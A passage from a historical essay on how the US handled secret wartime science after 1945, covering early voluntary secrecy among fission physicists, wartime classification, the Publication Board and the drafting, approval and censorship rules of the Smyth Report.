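# Postwar declassification of wartime science: the Smyth Report, the Radiation Laboratory Series and the future of classified AI safety findings

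## What wartime science was secret in 1945, and who could release it?

The United States organised its scientists for the Second World War as it had never done before, and it kept most of their findings secret. By August 1945 the government held a large stock of unpublished work on radar, atomic energy, chemistry and medicine, and officials had to decide what to declassify, or officially make public. The two best-known releases were the Smyth Report and the Radiation Laboratory Series. The Smyth Report, which the US Army issued that August, was the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the atomic bomb project. The 28 volumes of the Radiation Laboratory Series came out over the next eight years and covered most of the radar research of a wartime laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

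Secrecy on this scale was new to American science. Quist writes in *Security Classification of Information*, a history of American classification, that until the war the government had mostly guarded a small amount of military and diplomatic information.

### Physicists who held back their own papers

Physicists began to keep atomic research secret before any official asked them to. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, showed that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This splitting, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If it also releases neutrons, and enough of them split other nuclei, they start a self-sustaining chain reaction, and a bomb becomes conceivable.

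Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, proposed secrecy. *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's reconstruction from the physicists' own papers, traces the plan to 1935, when Szilard suggested that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. The leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the version he had in mind at the time.

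After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried again from New York. On 2 February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that publication might have to stop and that he would cable if American physicists agreed on any steps. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had just found the same thing. Fermi disliked secrecy (his first answer to Szilard had been "Nuts!"), but he agreed to go with the majority and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold the Columbia papers.

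On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a specific plan. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who discovered what and when. The journals would delay printing them while manuscripts circulated among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and Niels Bohr agreed to the plan despite his doubts. Joliot studied the question and replied that he preferred to publish.

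According to Weart, Joliot objected only partly on principle. He believed in the international fellowship of scientists, but he and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group seemed to be pushing. They feared losing priority, and with it the money for work on nuclear power. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. And an American press release had wrongly credited the Carnegie group with announcing the same discovery first, so there seemed to be little left to protect.

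The scheme needed every laboratory to take part, so one refusal ended it, and the Columbia papers went to print. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Weart links that paper to the start of official uranium research in Britain and Germany, where scientists who had read it alerted their governments.

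Szilard then acted on his own. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to delay his paper about reactors, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist who had judged secrecy hopeless the year before, now asked Fermi to keep back a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. Carbon absorbs very few, which makes graphite a good moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart and Quist both think that publication might have changed the German programme, but it is hard to claim more than that. The secret mattered because the German measurement happened to be wrong, which nobody at Columbia could have predicted.

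Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin made the practice general. Around the beginning of June 1940 he argued for censorship at a meeting of the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The council set up a committee on publications, with Breit in charge of uranium, and he started writing to journal editors at once. Under his plan, editors sent him any paper on fission before printing it. His committee cleared the harmless papers for publication and circulated the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. From the start, Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note thanking the authors for their public spirit.

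Within a few weeks the censorship was complete, but one important result had already appeared in print. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley on the first step by which uranium turns into plutonium, a second material for bombs. Louis Turner of Princeton had seen the connection with fission, which they had missed, and Szilard had persuaded him only weeks earlier to withhold his paper explaining it.

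Breit's plan was similar to the one Joliot had turned down, but the circumstances had changed. The war had already stopped French, British and German scientists from publishing on fission, so Breit mainly needed the Americans to cooperate. He was also writing from within the Academy rather than from a marginal position in someone else's laboratory. France was collapsing as his letters went out. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley group, told him that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

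### Civilian contracts and the Army's bomb project

In the same month, on 27 June 1940, President Franklin Roosevelt approved the government's own research organisation, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC). Its eight men, under the engineer Vannevar Bush, were to put civilian science to military use. A year later Roosevelt created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), also under Bush, which absorbed the NDRC. *Emergency War Agencies*, a wartime directory, lists OSRD among the civilian agencies in the Executive Office of the President, so it belonged to neither the Army nor the Navy. It worked mainly through contracts with universities and companies.

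One of these contracts, with MIT, created the Radiation Laboratory. The name was a cover for work on radar, which locates ships and aircraft by the echoes of short radio pulses. The laboratory did no nuclear work. About 15 physicists gathered there on 10 November 1940. Its director, Lee DuBridge, later wrote in Henney's *Index* (1953), the last volume of the laboratory's series, that the staff numbered over 400 at the time of Pearl Harbor and just under 4,000 at the end of the war. By then they had worked on some 100 models of radar set, and industry had produced more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that began in the laboratory.

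Many of the scientists were on leave from other universities, at first for a year at a time. In the spring of 1941 Congress had not yet voted the money for a second year, so MIT and John D. Rockefeller Jr. each underwrote half a million dollars to keep the staff from leaving.

The atomic bomb project began in the same civilian organisation. The NDRC absorbed an earlier government committee on uranium, and OSRD renamed it Section S-1 because the word "uranium" revealed too much. In October 1941 Roosevelt decided to speed up the work, and on 17 June 1942 he gave the Army responsibility for it. The Army formed the Manhattan District, which General Leslie Groves soon commanded. The project grew far larger than anything in the radar programme. It had laboratories at Los Alamos and Chicago and uranium separation plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and twelve corporations had major roles. At its peak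 it employed more than 100,000 people, most of them to build and run the plants.

### Markings, clearances and compartments

Officers had to trust civilians with weapons secrets, and many in the lower ranks doubted that they could, so Bush's committee set out to show that civilians could keep them. As Quist recounts, its members took an oath of allegiance and required one from their staff, and chief investigators signed secrecy pledges. At its second meeting, in August 1940, the committee adopted the Army's and Navy's secrecy procedures and agreed to follow the stricter rule wherever the two differed. Whoever wrote a document gave it a provisional classification, and the committee's secretary made the final decision.

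A classification marking determined who could see a document and how they had to handle it. The Army's regulation of June 1941 had three grades: Secret, Confidential and Restricted. Secret covered material whose disclosure "might endanger national security", as quoted in the CIA's *Classified Information Protection*. Top Secret first appeared in the edition of 15 March 1944, according to an official who went through the Army's files and recorded the date in the CIA's *Army Regulation 380-5* (1971). Even the lowest grade, Restricted, kept a document from the public. In the Manhattan District's security manual of November 1945, that grade included technical information described as "relatively unimportant".

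A marking was of little use without a list of people who could read the document. The NDRC asked the Army or the Navy, whichever had sponsored the research, to clear its key employees (approve them for access). OSRD extended this to all employees who were to see classified information. Under a rule called compartmentalisation, even a cleared person received only the information that his own task required.

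Quist shows that Bush's civilians adopted compartmentalisation first, to reassure the Army, although scientists who chafed at it later tended to blame the Army. The NDRC's own secretary afterwards thought that the committee had not needed such a rigid system, but that the system had probably made the services more willing to share their secrets early on, when the committee had no track record.

Groves took the rule further, as Roosevelt had wanted. In a June 1943 letter quoted in Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, Roosevelt told J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, that the programme must be "even more drastically guarded" than other secret war work. People in the Manhattan District received only the information they needed to do their jobs. Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory had to follow elaborate protocols to exchange results. Quist finds at least one case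 in which compartmentalisation significantly delayed the work. He also repeats an allegation, which he does not vouch for, that it nearly led to an accidental chain reaction in one of the Oak Ridge plants.

### Who could let information out

The Manhattan District treated all atomic information as secret from the moment it was created. Quist notes that the District's leaders gave little thought to principles of classification or declassification until the war was nearly over.

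President Harry Truman had the final say over releasing atomic information. Groves ordered the rules for the Smyth Report, and in November 1945 he asked a panel of project scientists to draft a general policy. Both went to Truman for approval, and the British, as partners in the project, agreed to the Smyth Report beforehand. This lasted until 1 January 1947, when a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over under a new law that made atomic information secret until officially released.

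Authority over radar and the rest of wartime research was more spread out. OSRD had paid for much of the work and had its own publishing plans, but the Army and Navy had a say in what came out. The three sometimes acted together. For example, a Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy released a booklet for OSRD and the War and Navy Departments, and OSRD put it on sale (Scientific Research and Development Office, 1945, the name library catalogues use for OSRD).

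On 8 June 1945, while the war with Japan was still going on, Truman signed *Executive Order 9568*, which set up a general procedure for releasing classified science. It gave the Director of War Mobilization and Reconversion, then Fred Vinson (The New York Times, 1945), authority to review all classified scientific and technical information that any federal agency had developed or paid for. The Director first had to discuss a proposed release with the agency that held the information. If the agency objected, he could still recommend release to the Secretary of War, the Secretary of the Navy or both, depending on whose interests were at stake, and their decision was final.

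The President could also exempt a field from the procedure by declaring it a "closed field of information." The order names no such field, but the obvious candidate is the atomic project, which was still secret that June.

The order created a Publication Board to advise the Director, who chaired it. The other members were the Attorney General and the Secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture, Commerce and Labor. The War and Navy Departments and OSRD could send liaison officers. On 25 August, Truman's *Executive Order 9604* (1945) extended the procedure to scientific and industrial information taken from the enemy, and made its "prompt, public, free and general dissemination" government policy. The Secretaries of War and the Navy kept the final say over releasing this information too.

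The volume of reports made the board's work difficult. In *The Publication Board*, an April 1946 account for librarians, Shaw passed on an estimate of tens of thousands of tons, much of it in manuscript or on a single poor microfilm, uncatalogued and scattered over half the world. He calculated that a hundred camera teams would need more than fifty years to film ten thousand tons. The board therefore interpreted "publication" broadly. Its staff numbered each declassified report, announced it with an abstract in a weekly bulletin and placed it in one of three government libraries, from which anyone could order a copy at cost. Only a few reports went into print. Where agencies had spare copies of formerly secret publications, the board had them send 130 of each for distribution to libraries, and more than 400 titles had gone out this way by mid-December 1945. OSRD's own technical reports began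 to reach libraries in 1946, according to CRL, a consortium of research libraries.

The Special Library Association's index (1949), which covers bulletins from 1946 to 1948, lists the first 95,000 numbers that the board and its successor, the Office of Technical Services, assigned to documents. The Library of Congress later held 160,000 of the reports on paper, according to *The 'PB' Collection* (Green, Hull and Scala, 2002). Neither figure measures how much American wartime science was released, because both include captured material; the 1949 index alone covers about 15,000 German patents. *OTS Publications* (Physics Today, 1948) described a bibliography of every atomic energy report that the American and British authorities had declassified and released through February 1948, which had only 523 entries.

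## Why did the US Army publish an account of the atomic bomb within days of using it?

The Smyth Report came out before the Army had any system for releasing atomic research paper by paper. The War Department gave it to reporters on 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima. In *The Smyth Report*, a historian's sketch of the document's origins, Wellerstein (2017) knows of no other case in which a concise history of a secret weapon appeared within days of the weapon's first use. Officials had been preparing the report since early 1944, and they wanted it out before anyone else could tell the story.

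### Drafting a report that might never appear

Several people had the idea of a public report at about the same time. In the autumn of 1943 Smyth was working at the bomb project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. He later remembered discussing such a report with the laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, and soon afterwards with James Conant, the president of Harvard, who helped Vannevar Bush oversee the project. Wellerstein traces the report to letters between Bush and Conant in March 1944. Smyth was offered the job of writing it that month, General Groves sent him a formal request in April, and the project's governing board, the Military Policy Committee, approved both the report and its author in May.

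Bush and Conant feared that the bomb would do political damage between its first use and the arrival of laws and international agreements to govern it, unless someone planned for that period, which the project's leaders called the "Interim". On 19 September 1944 they wrote to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that the government would have to publish information about the bombs once it had used them. They recommended a "rather detailed history" that gave the essential scientific facts and credited individual scientists. The Department of Energy quotes the letter in *Nuclear Energy and the Public's Right to Know*.

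Smyth had far more access than compartmentalisation normally allowed. He could visit the sites, read their documents and question their staff. He wrote part-time, in an office at Princeton with bars on the windows. A large safe blocked the door to the hallway, so the only way in was through the next room, where an armed guard sat day and night. Military couriers took his papers to Washington.

While writing the report, Smyth did not know whether it would ever be published. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, a 1962 article, he recalled that his first instructions were to make the draft very complete. He later received orders on what to leave out. He sent Groves an outline and a rough draft in August 1944 and had finished twelve of the thirteen chapters by February 1945.

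Groves and Conant thought the chapters were too technical for general readers. They also wanted more people named and less about Los Alamos. Groves wanted the names because he believed that crediting people would make leaks less likely, presumably because they would have less to gain from telling their own stories. Oppenheimer disliked the Los Alamos chapters because he thought the security cuts had removed most of what the laboratory did.

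Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, and two assistants then checked the text paragraph by paragraph against the rules, which mostly allowed what competent scientists already knew or could work out. In July couriers took copies to selected project leaders and brought back their written comments. Some reviewers had only a few hours with the manuscript. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the District's senior officer under Groves, wanted a statement that the Army had no responsibility for the report beyond asking Smyth to write it. Groves gave Smyth the credit but issued no such statement. Smyth dated his preface 1 July, and the text was final by the end of the month.

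### The case for informing citizens and the case for drawing a line

Smyth and Groves each gave a reason for the report in its opening pages, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in *Smyth Report*. "The ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens," Smyth wrote in his preface, and they could meet that responsibility wisely only if they were informed. He did not expect the average citizen to understand how a bomb worked, so he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain it to everyone else. Bush and Conant had proposed the report for much the same reason.

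In 1962 Smyth explained why he had thought publication worth the risk. Scientists around the world already knew the basic principles of the bomb before the American project began, and Hiroshima showed them that those principles could be turned into a practical weapon. From then on, any large industrial country with good scientists and engineers could build a bomb eventually. Secrecy could therefore only delay other countries, and officials had to weigh that delay against the value of public understanding. The value of the delay depended on how other countries would behave towards the United States after the war, which nobody could know in August 1945.

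This argument has no obvious limit. If citizens need facts to judge policy, they can nearly always use more. In 1962, after the government had released much more information, Smyth still thought the public had closer to the minimum it needed than to the maximum he would have liked.

Groves was more concerned with limiting disclosure. In his foreword, he wrote that the volume contained all the pertinent scientific information the government could release without harming national security. He told readers not to ask anyone connected with the project for more, and warned that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authorisation would be "subject to severe penalties under the Espionage Act".

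The warning was meant to give the project's staff a boundary they could use. Wellerstein puts the number of people who had worked on the bomb at about 500,000. While the project was secret, their rule was simply to say nothing, but that no longer made much sense once the President had announced the bomb. An engineer could now look up his own work in the report. He could talk about whatever he found there and had to assume that the rest was still secret. Reporters could use the report in the same way. In *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, the physicist von Hippel sees drawing this boundary as the report's main purpose.

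Groves first tried to keep local newspapers from printing anything about Hanford, the plutonium production site in Washington State, but their reporters found out a good deal anyway. He concluded that reporters who got even a small official story tended to be satisfied and file it away. Wellerstein thinks this experience shaped much of Groves's later policy. It was weak evidence, though, for how the national press and half a million former employees would behave once the war was over.

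One document could serve both arguments because each required an official list of facts that people could discuss. Smyth found it curious that those who wanted to release as much as possible and those who wanted to release as little as possible both supported the report. It suited Groves better than it suited the citizens whom Smyth asked to judge national policy. If they needed a fact that Smyth had left out, they had no lawful way to get it, and Groves had told them not to ask.

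### The rest of the publicity programme

The report was part of a larger public relations programme, which began in early 1944 according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account from the Department of Energy's technical information office (OSTI). Officials planned a series of press releases as well as the report, reasoning that releasing some information would make it easier to keep the most sensitive parts secret. According to Wellerstein, these plans were vague until early 1945.

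President Truman's announcement came first, on 6 August. Several people worked on it, and Arthur Page, a vice president of AT&T and a pioneer of corporate public relations, wrote the final text. The longer *Statement on the Atomic Bomb by Secretary of War Stimson* described the plants in some detail. It placed two of them on a government reservation of about 59,000 acres, eighteen miles west of Knoxville, and a third at Hanford. So the public already knew where the main plants were when the Smyth Report appeared.

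Groves also arranged for newspaper articles. In April 1945 he asked the managing editor of *The New York Times* to lend him its science writer, William Laurence, for the rest of the war, as The Conversation recounts in *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb*. Laurence wrote stories that the project could give to other newspapers, whose reporters could draw on them or copy them. Officials encouraged the copying. They expected an enormous demand for news about the bomb and preferred to meet it themselves.

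A new press office, the Manhattan Project Public Relations Organization, was to handle any remaining questions from the press, government officials and companies, so that answers came from one place.

All this would keep newspapers busy, but it could do little about physicists, who worried officials more than reporters did. Scientists outside the project could work out a fair amount for themselves, and many of those inside it would soon return to universities. This worry strongly influenced the decision about whether to publish the report.

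### Stimson, the British and Truman decide

On 1 August 1945 Stimson discussed the draft with Groves and two assistants, Harvey Bundy and George Harrison. He wrote in his diary, which Ptak (2008) transcribes, that the draft was about two hundred pages long and he could not possibly read it. He went over an outline and the arguments on each side.

Stimson was much blunter than Smyth's preface about the report's purpose, which he said was to "backfire reckless statements by independent scientists" once the bomb had become public. He meant forestalling them, as firefighters burn a strip of ground ahead of a forest fire to stop it spreading. Stimson wrote that he and his colleagues would all have much preferred to publish nothing if they could have been sure of preventing such statements, but they could not control the scientists. Groves, whom he called "a very conservative man", had therefore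 decided that a careful official statement was the lesser evil, because it would "take the stage away from the others".

This diary entry is the best evidence for why the report came out so quickly. An official account could only become the main one if it appeared before the unofficial ones. The entry also suggests that informing citizens would not have been reason enough for Stimson, who discussed the decision almost entirely in terms of security. Groves may have been keener than the diary implies, since Wellerstein thinks he had favoured release all along. Either way, Stimson admitted that he was "much influenced" by Groves's support, and he put off the decision until the next day.

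On 2 August the group met again for two hours in Stimson's office, this time with Conant, Tolman and two British representatives. Groves and Conant tried to assure Stimson that the report would not give vital secrets to the Soviet Union. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists in America, had not read the report either. He could not see why the Americans wanted to publish it, and he was alarmed when he did read it.

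Groves and Conant met Chadwick again, and he came to accept a version of Groves's argument that, because the project was so unusual, a report of this kind might be needed to protect the facts that mattered. Wellerstein says that the British gave way under pressure. The bookseller Robin Halwas, in *A General Account of the Development of Methods of Using Atomic Energy*, goes further and says that Truman released the report against British and Canadian advice. Halwas's account fits Chadwick's first reaction better than his final one.

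By now the Army had printed a thousand copies at the Pentagon, which Groves kept locked in his office. Smyth had earlier asked Datus Smith, the director of Princeton University Press, whether the government could rent the press's printing plant during a two-week summer shutdown to produce 5,000 copies of a top secret report. Smith declined. He found it hard to imagine why anyone would need that many copies of a top secret report, and he thought the printing could easily run late, leaving his staff locked out when they returned from holiday.

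They stayed there until Truman got back from the Potsdam conference. On the morning of 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, Stimson, Bush, Conant, Groves and a few others went to the White House and gave him the arguments for and against. In his memoirs, which Wellerstein quotes, Bush described Truman leaning back, staring at the ceiling and saying, "I regret that I have to make decisions such as this." After a pause, Truman told them to release the report and ended the meeting. Bush published this account twenty-five years later, so the quotation may not be exact. Nobody disputes that Truman made the decision himself, which Wellerstein considers unusual for him on atomic matters.

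### Two release dates and a missing title

The War Department released the report in stages, so accounts date the release to either 11 or 12 August. It gave copies to journalists on Saturday 11 August and let radio stations use them from 9 p.m. that day. Newspapers had to wait for their Sunday editions on 12 August, the date that OSTI and most other official accounts use. Some writers, including von Hippel, date the report to September, when the printed editions reached the public.

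Groves made one late addition to the report that journalists received, a few sentences explaining that a bomb exploding high in the air leaves most of its radioactivity off the ground. Wellerstein thinks this was probably a reply to an article in *The New York Times* on 8 August, in which a scientist once connected with the project wrongly claimed that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years.

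Smyth's report was supposed to be called *Atomic Bombs*, but those words on the cover would have given the secret away to anyone who saw a copy before Hiroshima. Groves had the space left blank and ordered a rubber stamp so that someone could add the title in red just before release. In the rush, nobody stamped any copies except those deposited for copyright. The long subtitle, which began *A General Account of the Development of Methods*, therefore became the title. It was so clumsy that people called the document the Smyth Report instead. Smyth was pleased but a little embarrassed, because while writing it he had never been sure that it would carry an author's name.

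On 13 August the report was copyrighted in Smyth's name to stop anyone else from claiming it, but a notice on the report allowed anyone to reproduce all or part of it.

### Who bought it

Smyth still had to find a commercial publisher. Editors at McGraw-Hill found the text dull and rather technical and suggested a rewrite. He refused because he would have had to clear a new version with the censors. Princeton University Press agreed to publish the report as it stood if Groves approved, and Smyth made it a condition that he receive no royalties.

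Paper was scarce, and the publisher could at first find enough for only 30,000 copies, half of what it wanted. The printers had already started on these when more became available, so they held the presses for three hours while a train brought it in. Bookshops received the first copies on 10 September, and the Government Printing Office published its own edition about ten days later.

The book spent fourteen weeks on *The New York Times* best-seller list, from 14 October 1945 to 20 January 1946, although many booksellers had expected it to sell badly because it was so technical. By the time the book went out of print in 1973, Princeton had printed it eight times and sold 62,612 paperbacks and 64,129 hardbacks, nearly 127,000 copies in all. These figures exclude the separately sold government edition, the full reprint in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in autumn 1945, and translations that eventually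 appeared in more than 40 languages.

Some of the buyers were the people Groves most wanted to reach. At Oak Ridge the staff welfare organisation sold 8,000 copies.

Sales figures don't measure how well the public understood the book or whether it helped anyone judge policy. Smyth thought it had helped. In 1962 he pointed to the debate that led Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, and he found it hard to see how that debate could have happened with less information. He was not a neutral judge of his own report, and he conceded that people probably paid attention to the facts only because the bomb was so dramatic. By then, some officials had charged that the report had helped the Soviet Union.

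Smyth also believed that Groves's boundary had prevented further unofficial releases. But by early November 1945 the scientists were pressing for more openness, and the project's contractors wanted the Army to declassify reports on their own wartime work. In response, Groves set up the panel on general policy and put Tolman in charge.

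## What did the Smyth Report disclose, and what was cut from it?

Smyth (1945) wrote in the preface to the Princeton edition of the Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, that secrecy had affected both the report's content and its "general emphasis". Whoever decided that content also decided what the project's former staff could say in public, because the report set the limit on what they could discuss.

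On Groves's orders, Tolman and Smyth wrote the first declassification rules for the bomb, and Conant approved them. Wellerstein dates the rules to April 1945, and the earliest written version he cites is in a letter from Groves to Smyth of 21 May. Most of the report had been drafted by then, so Smyth and Tolman used the rules mainly to cut it.

### The rules and a misreading of them

Quist takes the rules from the Army's official history, which quotes Groves's letter. An item could go into the report if:

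- I. (A) it was important for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or (B) it was of true scientific interest and would probably help American scientists in their work; *and*
- II. (A) competent scientists generally knew it already, or (B) they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded; *or*
- III. (A) it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or (B) a group of 15 competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

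Smyth also had to leave out the actual construction of an atomic bomb.

Quist says these rules required an item to meet at least one requirement in each of the three categories, but the text he prints has "or" between II and III. On his reading, a fact that scientists could already deduce also had to be harmless or easy to discover. The printed wording required an important or interesting fact to meet a requirement in II or III, but not necessarily both.

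The printed wording is almost certainly right. Wellerstein, who cites a copy of Groves's letter, also treats II and III as alternatives. In his summary of the rules, everything in the report had to be already known, fairly obvious or of no real bearing on bomb production.

The report itself also supports this reading. Smyth recorded that Los Alamos got its cyclotron, a particle accelerator, from Harvard, and that the bottom pole piece of its magnet was laid on 14 April 1943. No outsider could have known or deduced these details. If Quist were right, Smyth would have had to cut them, along with most of the report's administrative history. But Groves wrote in his foreword, reprinted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, that there was no reason to withhold that history.

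Quist's reading would also make the last category almost redundant, because if competent scientists already know something or can deduce it, 15 of them can presumably find it out within a year.

Grammatically, the rule can also be read more loosely, as allowing harmless facts that were neither important nor interesting. This makes little practical difference, since trivial facts would have been left out of the report even without a security rule.

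As late as 31 July, officials changed the wording of the release rule from "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced". This made the rule stricter, because before passing something a censor now had to be confident that other scientists would work it out. The change probably came too late to affect much, as the text was final by the same date.

The college-laboratory condition was the most original part of the rules. Groves's advisers used it to estimate the value of secrecy by asking how many people an outsider would need, how senior they would have to be, what equipment they would use and how long they would take. A discovery would meet the condition if it needed only a blackboard or a small accelerator, but not if it needed a factory or a material that only a factory could supply.

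### Applying the rules to four kinds of information

Chain-reaction physics easily meets the criteria for release, because nobody could follow the story of the project without it and scientists already knew its basic principles before the project began.

Smyth explained the physics at length in the printed report. A neutron inside a block of uranium can split a nucleus, escape from the block, or be absorbed by the uranium or an impurity without causing fission. The chain reaction continues if fission produces as many neutrons as these processes use up. Neutrons are less likely to escape from a larger block, so there is a critical size beyond which nothing can prevent a chain reaction. In the chapter on the bomb, Smyth added that such principles "had been well established before the Los Alamos project was set up", wording very close to that of the rules.

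Plutonium metallurgy, the work of purifying and shaping the metal, did not meet the rules for disclosure. It was important to the story, but it had a direct bearing on making bombs, and a college laboratory could not have repeated the work within a year because outsiders had no plutonium to experiment with. Smyth therefore did not explain how the staff of the Chemistry and Metallurgy Division had solved the problem. He listed the "purification and fabrication" of plutonium among the problems that scientists had hardly touched by April 1943 and named the division's two heads, J. W. Kennedy and C. S. Smith.

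Production rates for uranium-235 and plutonium were even more clearly unsuitable for release, because another government could have used them to estimate how many bombs the United States had. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had revealed only a minimum. In the bomb chapter, Smyth wrote that early experiments had to use "minute quantities" of both materials until more became available, but he gave no amounts. The Tolman Committee put production capacities and stockpiles in its most restricted class in November 1945.

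The existence of implosion is a harder case. Implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, sets off a nuclear explosion by compressing plutonium with ordinary explosives. It was important to the story and obviously relevant to bomb production, so under the rules its disclosure depended on whether outsiders could guess or discover it for themselves.

There is some evidence that outside physicists could work out details the Smyth Report left out. After it was published, a group at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars to do this. They had spent the war on radar and sonar and had no part in the bomb project. Mark Goodman, whose father was the youngest member, wrote in the Princeton Alumni Weekly that they turned their notes into a book and submitted it in 1946. Security concerns held it up until 1948. Nobody formally censored the group, but they gave in to persuasion and dropped their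 discussion of implosion.

According to Wellerstein (2012), in *A tale of openness and secrecy*, nine physicists wrote the manuscript to show that scientific secrecy was futile. They were young and worked under an assistant professor. The group was smaller than the 15 specified in the rules, and it needed little more than a year at most. The comparison is imperfect because they started from the Smyth Report and Goodman doesn't explain how they came upon implosion. Still, it suggests that a censor who applied only the three categories might have had to allow the bare idea of implosion.

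Smyth's report left implosion out completely. The separate ban on describing a bomb's construction probably explains this better than the three categories do. The ban cannot have been absolute, because Smyth described the gun method, in which one piece of bomb material is fired at another. He called it "the obvious method", which is presumably why he could include it. He also listed an Explosives Division under the chemist George Kistiakowsky next to the Ordnance Division, but did not connect it to implosion.

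The chapter on gaseous diffusion, one of the methods of separating uranium-235, could look complete despite what was cut. Diffusion works by pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter isotope passes through slightly faster. Smyth gave the principle and some simple calculations. He did not describe how to make the barriers, and Wellerstein says most of that information was still classified in 2017. Smyth barely hinted that the gas was extremely corrosive, and he left out the remedy, which was to coat the equipment in nickel. Wellerstein calls this a simple enough idea, and a good chemist might well have guessed it, so the censors evidently withheld some facts that others could have deduced.

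In 1962 Smyth named the barriers as one of the major secrets he had kept. Another was that xenon, which forms inside a working reactor, absorbs so many neutrons that it nearly stopped the Hanford plant from operating. The Army's August version alluded to this kind of poisoning in one sentence, which Groves had removed from the Princeton edition.

Smyth argued that the omitted facts were enormously valuable to bomb builders but of little importance to a general understanding of the project. He was probably right about xenon, but the argument is less convincing for engineering and chemistry as a whole. To judge how long the American monopoly would last, a citizen needed some idea of which parts of the work had been hard, even without the solutions. The rules covered individual facts, and none required the published facts to give a balanced picture.

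### The Los Alamos chapter from draft to print

Smyth had already backed away from the plan for a complete draft when he sent Oppenheimer his first version of the Los Alamos chapter on 1 February 1945. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) quotes a letter in which he explained that he had "omitted nearly all numerical values for constants". He thought the numbers would add little and might force a complete revision before publication. He also suggested that Oppenheimer have Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the laboratory, look at the draft.

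In other ways Smyth still wrote frankly. He included a critical comment on the choice of site, and similar comments in other chapters, fully expecting them to be cut. He wanted the original draft at least to record that people had held such opinions.

Oppenheimer was busy and did not answer, and Smyth wrote again on 6 April with another draft. Groves and Conant had told him that Oppenheimer disliked the chapter as a whole, but they could not pass on any specific criticisms. "I have not found the writing or this report an easy assignment," Smyth added. He went on to announce larger cuts, but these cannot have been the only cause of Oppenheimer's complaint, which must have been about the earlier draft.

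Those cuts removed most of what the laboratory had done. Smyth had to cut the comment on the site. He could state the ordnance problem, which was how to turn the material into a working weapon, but not any approach to solving it. The nuclear physics could stay, but Groves wanted the metallurgy out, along with "a considerable amount of the chemistry", because the average scientist could hardly do such work without supplies and materials he could not get.

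Groves's objection to the metallurgy and chemistry resembles the college-laboratory condition that he sent to Smyth six weeks later. Smyth was understandably unsure how to apply the condition. If outsiders could not do the work without plutonium, a description of it would be of little use to them and might seem safe to publish. Groves's position makes more sense if he was thinking of foreign governments, which could eventually make their own plutonium. A published description would then save them the part of the work that took longest to repeat.

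Oppenheimer finally replied on 14 April with a list of corrections that ran to at least page 42 of the draft. Some were small, such as moving one date from December to October, replacing "mass" with "radius" and suggesting "surprise" instead of "setback". Smyth had also called some theoretical behaviour well known, but Oppenheimer pointed out that he and his colleagues were not sure the theories were right.

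Oppenheimer's longest comments were on the history of implosion. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist at the laboratory, had proposed it at a conference in April 1943. The mathematician John von Neumann took it up again that autumn, Edward Teller and Hans Bethe worked on the theory, and after much argument the laboratory gave it overriding priority late in the year. Oppenheimer wrote this three months before the first bomb test, and he thought the fundamentals were already solved. Almost none of his corrections affected the published text, because they concerned material that the censors removed.

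The cuts left a short administrative history and a very basic discussion of how a bomb might work. Most of the technical part appears under the heading "State of knowledge in April 1943", and Wellerstein notes that the story hardly moves past that date. Presenting the science as of that date suited the rules, because other competent physicists could work out for themselves roughly what was believed just before the laboratory opened, but not most of what it discovered later.

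Wellerstein guesses that the critical comment on the site was about its remoteness. If so, a milder version survived in the printed chapter, which mentions a winding mountain road and the lack of a library or an adequate power plant, and says that the staff's efforts largely overcame the "handicaps of the site".

Hanford received even less coverage. By Wellerstein's count, the final report has two paragraphs on it, although the site used a fifth of the project's resources and three of the thirteen chapters deal with plutonium. Much of Hanford's achievement was in chemistry and engineering. Its staff ran huge plants that extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, and the rules allowed few of their methods to be published.

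### Why physics took over the story

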